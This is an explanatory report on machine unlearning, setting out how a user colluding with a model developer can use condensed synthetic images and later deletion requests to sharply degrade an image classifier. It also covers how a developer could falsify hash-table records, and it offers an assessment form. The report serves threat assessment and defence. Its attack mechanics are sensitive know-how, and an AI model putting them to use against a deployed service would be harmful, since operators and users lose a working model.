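# Collusion between a user and a model developer in machine unlearning: how to assess the threat

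## How data are removed from a trained model, and who takes part

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. It is usually done because someone whose photographs or medical records were in the training set asks for their removal. Granting these requests lets users change the model, and some may do so in bad faith. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one form of this abuse, which it calls user-developer collusion, in which a malicious user cooperates with the company that trained the model and has seen all of its training data.

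### Why deleting the record is not enough

The influence of a training example is spread throughout a model, so it cannot be deleted like a database row, which sits in one place. Training a neural network starts with random values for its parameters, the numbers (often millions) that determine its output for a given input. The training program takes a small batch of examples and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. It changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch, starting from the updated values. An image in the tenth batch therefore affects the tenth update and every later one, and deleting the image file afterwards changes none of the parameters.

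*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence among four reasons why removal is hard. Nobody also has an efficient way to measure how a single example affected a deep network's parameters. The batches come in random order, so two training runs on identical data can give different models. And many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, so there is no single "model without this image" to aim for.

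A deleted record's remaining influence on a model can reveal private information. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer whether a particular record was in its training set. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, give the example of a model that predicts bankruptcy risk, where learning that a person's record was in the training set could expose their bankruptcy history. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges businesses to erase personal data "without undue delay". Graves and colleagues argue that a company could be liable if it deletes the record but leaves the model unchanged, and an attacker then extracts private information from the model.

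The idea of unlearning is slightly older than the GDPR, which dates from 2016. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Bourtoule and colleagues cite similar provisions in California and Canada, and designed their method to satisfy them.

### From a photograph to a deletion request

Ma and colleagues ran many of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a standard image-recognition network called ResNet18. The trained classifier labelled 89.5% of the test images correctly. Suppose one of the dog pictures in the training set came from a woman who sent in a photograph of her own dog. She is a contributor, meaning a user whose data helped to train the model and who may ask for that data to be removed. The developer, often an outside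 contractor, collects her photograph along with everyone else's and trains the network, so it sees the entire training set. It then hands the model to the operator, which owns it from then on, runs it as an online service and handles deletion requests. Papers also call the operator the model owner, the provider or the server.

A year later she asks the operator to remove the photograph. The operator checks that it was in the training set, applies an unlearning method and replaces the online model with the changed one. She cannot directly tell whether any of this happened. Checking is the job of an auditor, perhaps a regulator, who tests whether deleted data still influence the model. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) analyses an arrangement in which the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the output probabilities, without seeing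 the parameters. The auditor also has to allow for an operator that carries out only part of the removal, or none of it. Proofs of unlearning, in which the operator supplies cryptographic evidence that it ran the procedure, are a separate approach. Ma and colleagues' scenario has no auditor.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, treat developer and operator as two jobs of one "server", which may or may not be done by separate organisations. The separation matters a good deal for collusion, because an operator that outsources training depends on a developer it does not control for both the model and the account of what went into it.

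### What counts as removal

The simplest way to grant the woman's request is to discard the model and train a new one on the other 49,999 images. This is exact unlearning. Because training involves chance, Bourtoule and colleagues call unlearning exact when training on a data point and then unlearning it yields the same distribution of models as never training on it.

Retraining need not cover the whole model. Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA, splits the training set into parts called shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A deletion requires retraining only the small model whose shard held the photograph. With 20 shards, and saved checkpoints within each, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple dataset of purchase records, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the much harder ImageNet image collection, it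 was only 1.36 times as fast, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. The speed-up also disappears when many deletions arrive together. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, calculated that changes to as few as 150 points are enough to affect all 20 shards.

Costs like these explain the appeal of approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing parameters to imitate retraining. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard for how good the imitation has to be. The standard is modelled on differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person, and uses two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For any test that someone could apply to a model's parameters, the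 chance that the unlearned model passes may be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance that a retrained model passes, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so if retrained models pass some test 20% of the time, unlearned ones may pass it at most about 22% of the time, plus δ. Guo and colleagues describe δ as an upper limit on the probability that the guarantee given by ε alone fails.

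In symbols, write $A$ for the training algorithm, $D$ for the training set, $D_u$ for the data to delete, $U$ for the unlearning method, and $S$ for any set of possible models. $U$ meets the (ε, δ) standard if, for every $S$,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_u) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus D_u) \in S] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus D_u) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_u) \in S] + \delta$$

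Full retraining satisfies both lines with ε = δ = 0, which is the exact case.

Requiring the unlearned parameters to be numerically close to the retrained ones is not enough to hide that a removed example was used in training. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training example has its own weight. If that weight would be zero without the example, any value above zero after removal, however small, reveals that the example was there. They therefore add enough random noise during training to hide whatever the removal leaves behind.

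Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof that the method meets the standard for stated values of ε and δ. The early proofs covered only simple models. Guo and colleagues' proof applies only to a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and Warnecke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that similar guarantees were out of reach for deep networks. Koloskova and colleagues have since given such a guarantee for a method that continues training on the retained data while adding noise at every step. Their proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, sort approximate methods into those without certificates, those certified for convex models and those certified for non-convex models.

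A certificate concerns the traces of the deleted data and may not guarantee accuracy. In Koloskova and colleagues' version of the definition, the unlearned model can be compared with the output of any algorithm that has no access to the deleted data, not only the original training algorithm. A method that overwrote every parameter with random noise would therefore satisfy this definition with ε = δ = 0, even though the resulting classifier would be useless.

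### Four ways to adjust the parameters

Ma and colleagues tested four approximate methods, none of which has a certificate on a deep network such as ResNet18. Below, $\theta$ stands for the current parameters and $\theta'$ for the parameters after unlearning. The loss on an example $z$ is $\ell(z,\theta)$, and its gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The rate $\tau$ is a small positive number that sets the step size.

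**Negative gradient.** Ordinary training moves the parameters against the gradient. This method moves them along it, so that the model gets worse on the deleted images:

$$\theta' = \theta + \tau \sum_{z \in D_u} \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

The negative gradient method stores nothing beyond the model and needs a few gradient computations on the images in the request, but it may leave information about those images in the model. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried to remove 100 CIFAR-10 images from a small network. A network retrained without those images misclassified 19.3% of them, while the network treated with negative gradient still classified all of them correctly. When they removed a whole class, the error rates matched those of retraining, but the treated networks relearned the deleted images very quickly when trained on them again, which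 suggests that the information had stayed in the parameters.

**First-order update.** Warnecke and colleagues pair each deleted example $z$ with an altered copy $\tilde z$, for instance the same image with some values changed. The update moves the parameters towards fitting the copies and away from fitting the originals:

$$\theta' = \theta - \tau \Big( \sum_{\tilde z} \nabla \ell(\tilde z, \theta) - \sum_{z \in D_u} \nabla \ell(z, \theta) \Big)$$

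Without the copies, the first sum vanishes and the rule becomes negative gradient. Like negative gradient, the full rule stores nothing beyond the model. It requires computing two gradients per deleted example and tuning $\tau$ against some measure of whether the data have been removed.

**Second-order update.** Here the inverse of the Hessian $H$ takes the place of $\tau$. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction:

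$$\theta' = \theta - H^{-1} \Big( \sum_{\tilde z} \nabla \ell(\tilde z, \theta) - \sum_{z \in D_u} \nabla \ell(z, \theta) \Big)$$

The Newton step is shorter where the loss curves more sharply, so there is no learning rate to tune. For least-squares regression, whose loss is exactly quadratic, Guo and colleagues show that this step, computed with the Hessian of the remaining data, gives exactly the same model as retraining. The operator can store the Hessian in advance, but for $p$ parameters it has $p^2$ entries, and with $n$ training examples the time to compute and invert it grows as $np^2 + p^3$. Warnecke and colleagues tested a language network with 3.3 million parameters, whose Hessian would have had about eleven trillion entries. They approximated the inverse instead and finished the update in under 30 seconds, but with weaker theoretical guarantees.

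**Amnesiac unlearning.** Graves and colleagues work from records of the training run. During training, the program logs which examples went into each batch $b$ and the change $\Delta_b$ that the batch made to the parameters. Deletion means subtracting the changes from every batch in $B_u$, the batches that contained deleted data:

$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{b \in B_u} \Delta_b$$

The method stores a record as large as the model for every batch that might need undoing, and deletion then requires only subtractions. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) adds that logging must be in place before training starts, so an operator whose developer kept no logs cannot use the method.

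Subtraction does not produce the same model as retraining. Graves and colleagues take a model trained on three batches and undo the second. The third batch's update stays unchanged, although it would have been different without the second. Subtraction also discards what other images in the same batches contributed. If batches hold 32 images and training passes through the data 50 times, removing the dog photograph undoes 50 updates, each of which also included contributions from 31 other images.

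When a deletion affects many batches, Graves and colleagues recommend a little further training afterwards to restore performance. Ma and colleagues ruled this out for all four methods because it would reuse other people's data, and they consider each reuse a privacy risk. Some operators will not face that restriction, so the accuracy losses in Ma and colleagues' experiments are best read as losses before any repair.

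### What a threat model states, and what a hash check does

An assessor who wants to know whether a service can withstand abuse first has to write a threat model, a description of who might abuse the service and how. It includes the attacker's goal, such as lowering the model's accuracy for everyone, causing errors on chosen inputs, or extracting private information. It also includes the actions open to the attacker, such as contributing images or filing deletion requests, and when the attacker can take them. Liu and colleagues distinguish a training phase, an unlearning phase and a post-unlearning phase. An attacker who can act during training can prepare data long before asking for their deletion.

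The remaining part is the attacker's knowledge, which Liu and colleagues grade as white-box (the attacker knows the parameters, the algorithms and the data), grey-box (some of these) or black-box (nothing about the model). These labels are rather coarse for assessing collusion. An attacker who has the full training set but has never seen the model is grey-box by their definition, yet their summary table lists one such attack, by Ma and colleagues, as black-box. An assessor would do better to record knowledge of the data and knowledge of the model separately.

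A user can commit a simple abuse by requesting the deletion of an image that was never in the training set and was altered to do damage. A hash check is meant to stop this. A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint. Before training, someone computes the fingerprint of every training image and stores it in a table; in Ma and colleagues' scenario, the operator has the developer do this. When a request arrives, the operator computes the uploaded image's fingerprint and looks for it in the table. If there is no match, the operator can refuse the request where the law allows.

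The strictness of the check depends on the kind of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so the check catches every alteration, including harmless ones such as a contributor's phone recompressing her photograph. For their check, Ma and colleagues cite a 2000 paper on robust image hashing, which produces fingerprints that stay the same, or nearly the same, when an image changes only slightly. This makes honest contributors less likely to be rejected, but a faint malicious alteration might also get through. With either kind of hash, a match establishes only that the image was in the training set. Liu and colleagues point out that such checks are therefore ineffective against an attacker who put the image there before training and now makes a truthful request to remove it.

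## Describing the collusion: what the user and the developer each contribute

Ma and colleagues build their attack on a truthful request of this kind. The attacker contributes some images before training, waits until the model is in service, and then asks the operator to delete them. The images match the fingerprints on file, so the request passes the hash check. Ma and colleagues call these images informative benign data. They are synthetic, correctly labelled examples that each summarise many real ones and do no harm in training. Making good summaries requires seeing the real data, and the developer has seen all of it, whereas a contributor normally sees only their own.

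### An honest trainer with data to sell

The developer in this threat model works for an outside company and trains the model properly, without weakening it or planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on certain inputs). The developer's only fault is that they may sell information about the training data.

The user has only the powers of an ordinary contributor. Ma and colleagues suggest a commercial motive, since a rival company could gain if the operator's service broke down. The user knows nothing about the network, its parameters or the operator's unlearning method, which is unusually little for an attacker. By comparison, the attacker in *Unlearn and Burn* (2024), a study of harmful deletion requests by a user alone, holds part of the training data, knows the unlearning algorithm and can at least query the model's loss on chosen examples. In the terms of *How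 to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025), Ma and colleagues' attacker is "system-agnostic", meaning without access to the system, but not "blind", which would mean not knowing the training set.

The developer contributes the data, including other people's data that the user cannot see. The user contributes the right to demand changes to the model, which the developer does not have once it has handed the model over. An employee of the developer who signs up as a contributor would have both and need no partner, so an assessor should ask which roles one person could combine as well as who might conspire with whom.

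The division of work also varies between services. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study attacks that recover deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. In their setup, the developer keeps the data, carries out the deletions and uploads each new model to a server that only hosts it. A corrupt developer would therefore control both the training and the unlearning. Hu and colleagues mention that a user might learn more by compromising the server, but they leave that case out of their analysis.

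### The window before training

Timing limits this collusion, because the user needs the developer's data before making the images and has to submit the images before training starts. The full sequence is:

1. Contributors send in their data, and the developer stores them.
2. While submissions are still open, the developer passes what it holds to the user.
3. The user makes a small set of summary images and contributes them like anyone else.
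4. The developer closes the training set, fingerprints every item, trains the model and hands it to the operator.
5. Some time later, the user asks the operator to remove the summary images, and the operator runs its unlearning method.

The window opens when other people's data arrives and closes when the training set is final. Ma and colleagues do not discuss how long it might last. Their experiments on collusion with the developer assume the case most favourable to the colluders, in which the user sees every other contribution and can still add to the training set.

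The window will vary a lot between services. If everyone submits by a single deadline, there is almost no window unless the developer accepts late entries. If the service collects data continuously and trains a new version every few months, the window reopens with each version, and a leak that came too late for one training run can be used in the next. A leak after the last training run is useless for this attack, though it may still be a serious privacy breach.

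### With the developer, with other contributors, or alone

Ma and colleagues compare three situations. A user who colludes with the developer has the whole training set. A user who colludes with a few other contributors has part of it. The experiments vary this share, called dataset knowledge, from 1% or 2% (depending on the dataset) to 10%. A user who works alone has nobody else's data and makes the summary images from a different but related collection. For example, to attack a model that reads digits set against photographic backgrounds, the researchers summarised plain handwritten digits. In all three situations, deleting the summary images reduced accuracy more than deleting ordinary data, and the loss was usually larger when the attacker had more of the training set.

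They concede that collusion with the developer "seems too ideal for the attacker" and include it to explore the attack's upper bound. The attacker working alone serves as the lower bound. They suggest that both alternatives to developer collusion may be more practical.

The difficulty of collusion among contributors depends on how much of the training data each one holds. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images. If every contributor had sent one photograph, the user would need 5,000 accomplices, and even the 2% level would take 1,000. Bribing one of the developer's employees looks much easier. But if the training data came from a dozen hospitals, a single hospital might hold a tenth of it, and Ma and colleagues' ranking would make sense. An assessor can settle this for a given service by checking the sizes of the largest contributions.

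The upper bound also covers only what the user knows. A developer can do more for the user than share data. In Ma and colleagues' design, the developer, who may be selling the data, also prepares the hash table against which the operator checks deletion requests, which gives it the means to help further. Their attack does not use this power or need it, since the user's images really are in the training set and match without any help.

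### How far the developer goes

It helps to separate three degrees of collusion, because they call for different defences and the evidence for them is very uneven.

In the mildest degree of collusion, the developer gives the user a copy of all or part of the training set and otherwise does its job. Ma and colleagues tested only this degree, and they did so by simulation. They took a public training set, made the summary images from it and added them before training. No experiment involved a real developer or an out-of-date copy of the data. Their tests with partial knowledge, which they present as collusion among contributors, also indicate how much an incomplete leak would help the user.

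A developer could go further by admitting chosen data to the training set, for instance by accepting the user's images after the deadline or waiving a limit on how many one person may send. Nobody appears to have tested this as a separate power. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the images enter the training set without having to pass any intake rules. The poisoning detectors they tried also failed to flag the images, so the user would not have needed the developer's help to get past those detectors. That help could matter more under other intake rules, such as a quota per person or a requirement that each image come from a real camera.

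The most serious degree is falsifying records. A developer that writes the hash table could enter fingerprints for images that were never in the training set. The operator would then accept requests to "remove" altered images, which is the abuse that the check exists to stop. The developer could also leave out the fingerprints of honest contributors, whose requests would then fail. The later section on records discusses who should keep the table. Researchers have studied false records, but with the provider acting alone. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of methods for verifying unlearning, assumes a dishonest provider that can manipulate training data and alter audit logs to convince a verifier that it has removed data when it has not.

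*Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) allows for malicious deletion requests but assumes that the training process is secure and the original parameters are trustworthy. That seems to rule out a developer who secretly adds chosen data to the training set, but a developer who trains the model correctly and sells a copy of the data satisfies both assumptions.

### A general framework for collusion, and its gap

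In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) offer what they describe as the first systematic framework for collusion between attackers on machine-learning systems. They define collusion as explicit coordination in which the outcome of one attacker's attack improves another attack. Their framework covers two forms. In one, an attacker tampers with the training data so that a later attack on the finished model works better. In the other, both attackers act after training, and the first learns something about the model or its data that the second needs.

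The framework describes each attacker by seven characteristics, including objective, role, and knowledge of the model and of the data. It has eight roles, finer than the three parties in Ma and colleagues' scenario:

| Party in Ma and colleagues' scenario | Roles in the framework |
|---|---|
| Contributor | Data owner, and client if they also use the service |
| Developer | Data provider (gathers and prepares the data) and model trainer |
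| Operator | Model owner and service provider |

The two remaining roles are the code provider, who supplies software libraries, and the model provider, who supplies network designs or pre-trained models. A developer may well depend on both.

In this framework, the attacker's knowledge of the data has four levels: no access, no overlap with the training set, partial overlap and full overlap. Collusion with the developer gives the user full overlap, and collusion with other contributors gives partial overlap. Ma and colleagues' lone user is harder to place because they have somewhat less knowledge than "no overlap" assumes. An attacker at that level knows the training data's distribution and can draw fresh samples from it, whereas the lone user has only a related collection with a different distribution.

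The framework also separates honest-but-curious attackers, who follow the procedure for their role but use whatever they can see, from malicious ones, who depart from it. A developer who only passes on data is probably honest-but-curious, even if it clearly breaks its contract, because it still trains the model as prescribed. It would be malicious if it accepted chosen data or falsified records. Duddu and colleagues' summary of attackers includes model trainers only as malicious parties who tamper with training, so it doesn't cover a trainer who follows the procedure but leaks data.

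Some of Duddu and colleagues' experiments measure how much it helps one attacker to receive training data from another, though the attacks are on privacy. The first attacker reconstructs training records from a model, and the second uses them to build imitation models on which to prepare an attack. In one test with photographs of celebrities, the second attacker tried to tell whether the training set was balanced between the sexes or 90% of one sex. Accuracy rose from 63.4% without reconstructed records to 87.7% when they made up three quarters of the attacker's data. But for membership inference, the detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms rose from 1.5% to 3.5% when half the data were reconstructions, then fell to 2.1% at three quarters. The researchers suspect that errors in the reconstructions accumulated. A colluding developer could avoid that problem by handing over the original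 records.

Duddu and colleagues argue that collusion matters only for requirements that an attacker cannot meet alone. Someone who holds the whole training set gains nothing from a partner who can work out which records were in it, and someone who holds part of it gains less than someone who holds none.

Applying the rule to deletion requests means asking what the user could find out without the developer. Ma and colleagues report that an attacker who knew a tenth of the training set did about as much damage as one who knew all of it, a result examined in a later section. If this holds for a given service, a user who can get a tenth elsewhere has little reason to pay the developer for the rest. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack on language models that works through ordinary deletion requests, without prior access to the training data or the model's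 internals. It damages the model's knowledge of something that no request mentioned, and a developer offering training data would add nothing to the attack.

The rule works well for knowledge, which a user can often get from several places, but it should not lead an assessor to dismiss the developer too quickly. Only someone who controls the training set or the hash table can admit an image late or write a false fingerprint, and a user without that control cannot do either, even if they already know all the data.

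The framework does not cover deletion requests, and unlearning appears neither among its eight risks nor among the further attacks that Duddu and colleagues list as outside its scope. It describes an attacker's interaction with a model by the number of queries, from none to unlimited, which leaves out requests that change the model. The framework can be extended, so an assessor could add accuracy loss through deletion as an objective and the deletion request as a form of interaction, then use Ma and colleagues' results as evidence that damage tends to increase with knowledge of the data. Duddu and colleagues call their guideline heuristic and based on correlations, so an assessor could use such an entry to justify running a test, but not to predict how much accuracy a service would lose.

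### How plausible the collusion is

No real case of a user and a developer colluding over deletion requests appears to be public, and Ma and colleagues do not cite one. This is weak reassurance, because the request looks like any other and an operator whose model got worse afterwards might well blame the unlearning method. The available evidence is about a separate question, whether insiders and contractors leak data they can see, and the record on that from 2025 and 2026 is fairly clear.

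The closest parallel comes from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the company's disclosure, reports that criminals bribed overseas support agents to copy account data for a small subset of its customers. The criminals wanted the data so they could trick those customers. They also demanded a $20 million ransom, which Coinbase refused to pay. The stolen records included addresses, phone numbers, government IDs and partial bank details, according to Roberts (2025) in Fortune. The agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to Molly White's newsletter. A later Fortune report (2025) covers a lawsuit accusing the outsourcing firm TaskUs of negligence, which the firm denies. It also quotes an unnamed source who said the hackers had targeted other outsourcing firms, in some cases successfully.

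This resembles the first degree of collusion in that outsourced workers had legitimate access to other people's data and an outsider paid them for copies. But the data were customer-support records, the purpose was fraud, and the case involved no model or deletion request.

The Coinbase case also weakens one argument for ignoring collusion. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) concerns training in which many clients keep their own data and a central server coordinates the work. Its main threat model assumes that the server does not collude, because large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run such servers, although an appendix extends the analysis to a colluding server. Coinbase is also a large company, but criminals bribed individual support agents there. An assessor who asks only whether the developer is reputable will overlook the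 bribery of individual employees.

AI companies let outsiders see some of their training data. Mercor, a contractor that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was hacked in 2026. *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists at least seven class actions. The Next Web (2026) reports that the breach may also have exposed how several AI companies select and label their data, because Mercor works inside all of their data pipelines. The breach shows how much information one contractor can hold, but because it was a hack, it doesn't show whether a contractor would sell that information. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) puts the number of OpenAI's contractors in the thousands. Several were fired for using AI to do work they were supposed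 to do themselves, which suggests that a client cannot be sure where its contractors' data come from.

Collusion may have motives other than money. Kolinichenko (2026), on the Russian news site Vesti, relays an AFP report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, accusing them of giving confidential information to outside evaluators. All three had publicly called for slower AI development, and the report mentions no payment. In the same month, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers called for tighter controls on employee access after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings.

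Training data also have a market price. Google paid $10 million for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America also summarises a WIRED report that brokers have offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for companies' internal files. These are open sales, but they suggest how much money could tempt a dishonest developer. They also suggest that the developer could find easier customers than a saboteur. A buyer who wants the data for training can use them at once, whereas a saboteur has to get images into the training set, wait for deployment and hope that the operator's unlearning method is vulnerable.

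On this evidence, a service that outsources training should treat it as a realistic risk that the developer will pass on data, whatever the buyer's purpose. The full sequence, from leak to harmful deletion request, is feasible in principle but has been shown only in simulation. Falsified records also deserve attention because a developer who prepares the hash table already has the opportunity to falsify them, and the operator can remove that opportunity without waiting for evidence that anyone has used it.

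### A form for the assessor

The form below describes one coalition, a set of parties that the assessor assumes will cooperate. The middle column contains the entries for the user-developer collusion that Ma and colleagues describe. A service with several plausible coalitions needs a copy for each.

| Item | Example: user and developer | This service |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects the data, trains the model, runs it and carries out deletions? | Developer collects and trains; operator runs the model and deletes | |
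| Who prepares the hash table? | Developer | |
| Could one person hold two of these roles? | Possible: a developer's employee could also contribute data | |
| Which parties cooperate, and what do they want? | One contributor and the developer; loss of accuracy for all users, and payment | |
| What does the developer do: pass on data, admit chosen data, falsify records? | Passes on data only | |
| What share of the training data does the user see? | All of it | |
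| What does the user know about the model and the unlearning method? | Nothing | |
| How long can the user contribute after the developer holds others' data? Does retraining reopen this window? | Long enough to see all other data; retraining not considered | |
| What does the user need from the developer, and could they get it elsewhere? | Training data; partly, from other contributors or similar public data | |
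| How large is the biggest single contribution? | Not stated | |
| What evidence supports these entries: a test, a comparable incident, or reasoning alone? | Simulation on public image datasets; no known real case | |

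## Why removing helpful data can damage a model

The summary images in Ma and colleagues' attack come from dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one to reduce the computation needed for training. A network can still learn a good part of the task from the smaller set. Deleting these images lowers accuracy more than deleting ordinary photographs does, for reasons that depend largely on how the unlearning method works.

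### Summarising a class in a few images

Ma and colleagues use a version called distribution matching, which Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, introduced. It handles one class at a time. For dogs, a neural network with random parameters turns every real dog picture into a short list of numbers, called features, and does the same with a handful of synthetic pictures. The program then adjusts the synthetic pixels until the two sets have nearly the same average features, and it does this across many different random networks. In symbols, the program looks for the synthetic set $M$ that solves

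$$\min_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{\vartheta,\omega}\left\| \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\varphi_\vartheta\big(a_\omega(x)\big)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\varphi_\vartheta\big(a_\omega(m)\big)\right\|^2$$

$T$ is the set of real images of the class that the attacker has seen. The function $a_\omega$ applies the same random change, such as a rotation or a crop, to real and synthetic images, and $\varphi_\vartheta$ is the network with random parameters $\vartheta$ that computes their features. The first sum averages the features over the real images, and the second averages them over the synthetic ones. The squared double bars give the squared distance between the two averages, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes its mean over random networks and changes. The result estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

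Suppose one network reduces each picture to two numbers, and the real dogs average (3, 1). Ten synthetic dogs that average (2, 1) score 1 on this network, and ten that average (3, 1) score 0. Meaningless pixels could probably match the average of any single network, but matching many networks is much harder, and the resulting CIFAR-10 images are recognisable. Because the objective compares only averages, it does not directly penalise synthetic images for being less varied than the real ones. *M3D* (2023) extends the matching to higher-order moments, which include the spread.

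None of this requires the developer's model. Zhao and Bilen also tried networks that had already been trained on the real data, and the summaries were about equally good. This is why the user in Ma and colleagues' scenario needs the developer's data but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

Zhao and Bilen tested their summaries by training new networks on them alone. On CIFAR-10, where the same kind of network reached 84.8% after training on all 50,000 images, accuracy on the test images was:

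| Images per class | Synthetic | Real, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 48.9% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 63.0% | 43.4% |

Ten synthetic images per class were more useful for training than fifty real ones. Part of the reason is how a classifier learns. Let $f$ be the features that reach the last layer, $p_k$ the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the weights feeding output $k$ is then $(p_k-y_k)f$. Zhao and Bilen point out that the mean gradient over a set of dog pictures is therefore a weighted average of their features. If synthetic dog pictures have the same average features as thousands of real ones, they change the last layer's weights in roughly the same direction. The match is only rough because pictures that the network gets badly wrong count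 for more in the gradient.

### The difference from poisoned data

By the end of training, a conventional poisoning attack has given the model a backdoor or reduced its accuracy, and removing the poisoned examples should improve it. Summary images have correct labels and features that resemble those of their class, so training on them helps the network predict correctly. Any harm comes later, when the operator removes them.

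"Helpful" needs some qualification, though. The images help a great deal when a network has little else to train on. Once they sit among tens of thousands of ordinary images, the help is too small to measure, as Ma and colleagues' own figures show. They trained models with and without the summary images and recorded accuracy on test images before any deletion:

| Dataset | With summary images | Without them |
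|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.06% | 98.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 93.56% | 93.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.52% | 89.72% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 64.38% | 64.11% |

### What retraining would have done

Ma and colleagues present this comparison as evidence that the images do no harm in training. The comparison is also a very good test of their explanation for the attack.

They argue that the model "loses crucial information that is integral to many normal samples". The right-hand column shows that a model trained without the deleted images does about as well as one trained with them, so those images were not the only source of that information. Exact retraining would produce such a model, so it should barely reduce accuracy.

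The total loss splits into two parts. Write $a_0$ for accuracy before the request, $a_r$ for accuracy after exact retraining and $a_u$ for accuracy after approximate unlearning:

$$a_0-a_u=(a_0-a_r)+(a_r-a_u)$$

The first bracket is the loss from no longer having the data, and the second is the loss added by the unlearning method. For amnesiac unlearning on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to 10.25%, the first bracket is 89.52 − 89.72 = −0.20 points and the second is 89.72 − 10.25 = 79.47 points. Nearly all the damage came from removing more than the request required.

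Ma and colleagues' definition of over-unlearning doesn't separate these parts. It compares accuracy after a malicious request with accuracy after an ordinary one, which shows that a request was unusually harmful but not why. Their account correctly describes the damaged model, which has lost information about ordinary images, but that information was also present in the 50,000 images that nobody asked to delete.

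The control has some limits. Each figure is a single number with no margin of error, and chance in training could easily produce differences this small. One difference was larger, in the tests of a user working alone. On selected classes from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of images of everyday objects, accuracy was 74% without summary images and 77.67% when they made up 1% of the data. It was 74.33% at 2%, so the larger difference looks more like noise than real help. Ma and colleagues' comparison of attacks lists theirs as working only against approximate unlearning, but they did not carry out a deletion request by retraining.

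*Data Duplication* (2025) reports a simpler case of redundancy. When copies of the deleted CIFAR-10 images stayed in the training set, a model retrained from scratch still classified 72.2% of the deleted images correctly. Deleting a summary image also leaves most of what it could contribute in the training set, because the attacker made it from photographs that remain there, though it is not a copy of any one of them.

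Exact retraining can damage a model when the removed data have no substitute. If one hospital supplied every example of a rare disease and withdrew its data, the model would lose its ability to recognize that disease, whichever unlearning method was used. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* points out that even perfect unlearning can change a model in ways its owner does not want. To tell whether damage comes from losing the data or from the unlearning method, an assessor can train a model without the disputed data and compare it with the unlearned one.

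### What the supporting analyses establish

Ma and colleagues also trained networks on summary images alone and on equal numbers of ordinary images. With one image per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.2% with summary images and about 13% with ordinary ones, close to Zhao and Bilen's figures. So one summary image holds more useful information than one ordinary image. The experiment doesn't show how much a network depends on that image when it also trains on 50,000 others, and the control is better evidence on that question.

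They then unlearned the images in these tiny training sets. Under amnesiac unlearning, the network trained on summary images lost 27.4 points of accuracy and the other lost 12.2, but both ended at 0.8%, so the first lost more only because it started higher. The deleted images were the entire training set, so subtracting their updates should return each network to its random starting parameters, and a random network should get about 10% right on ten classes. Ma and colleagues do not explain why accuracy fell below that.

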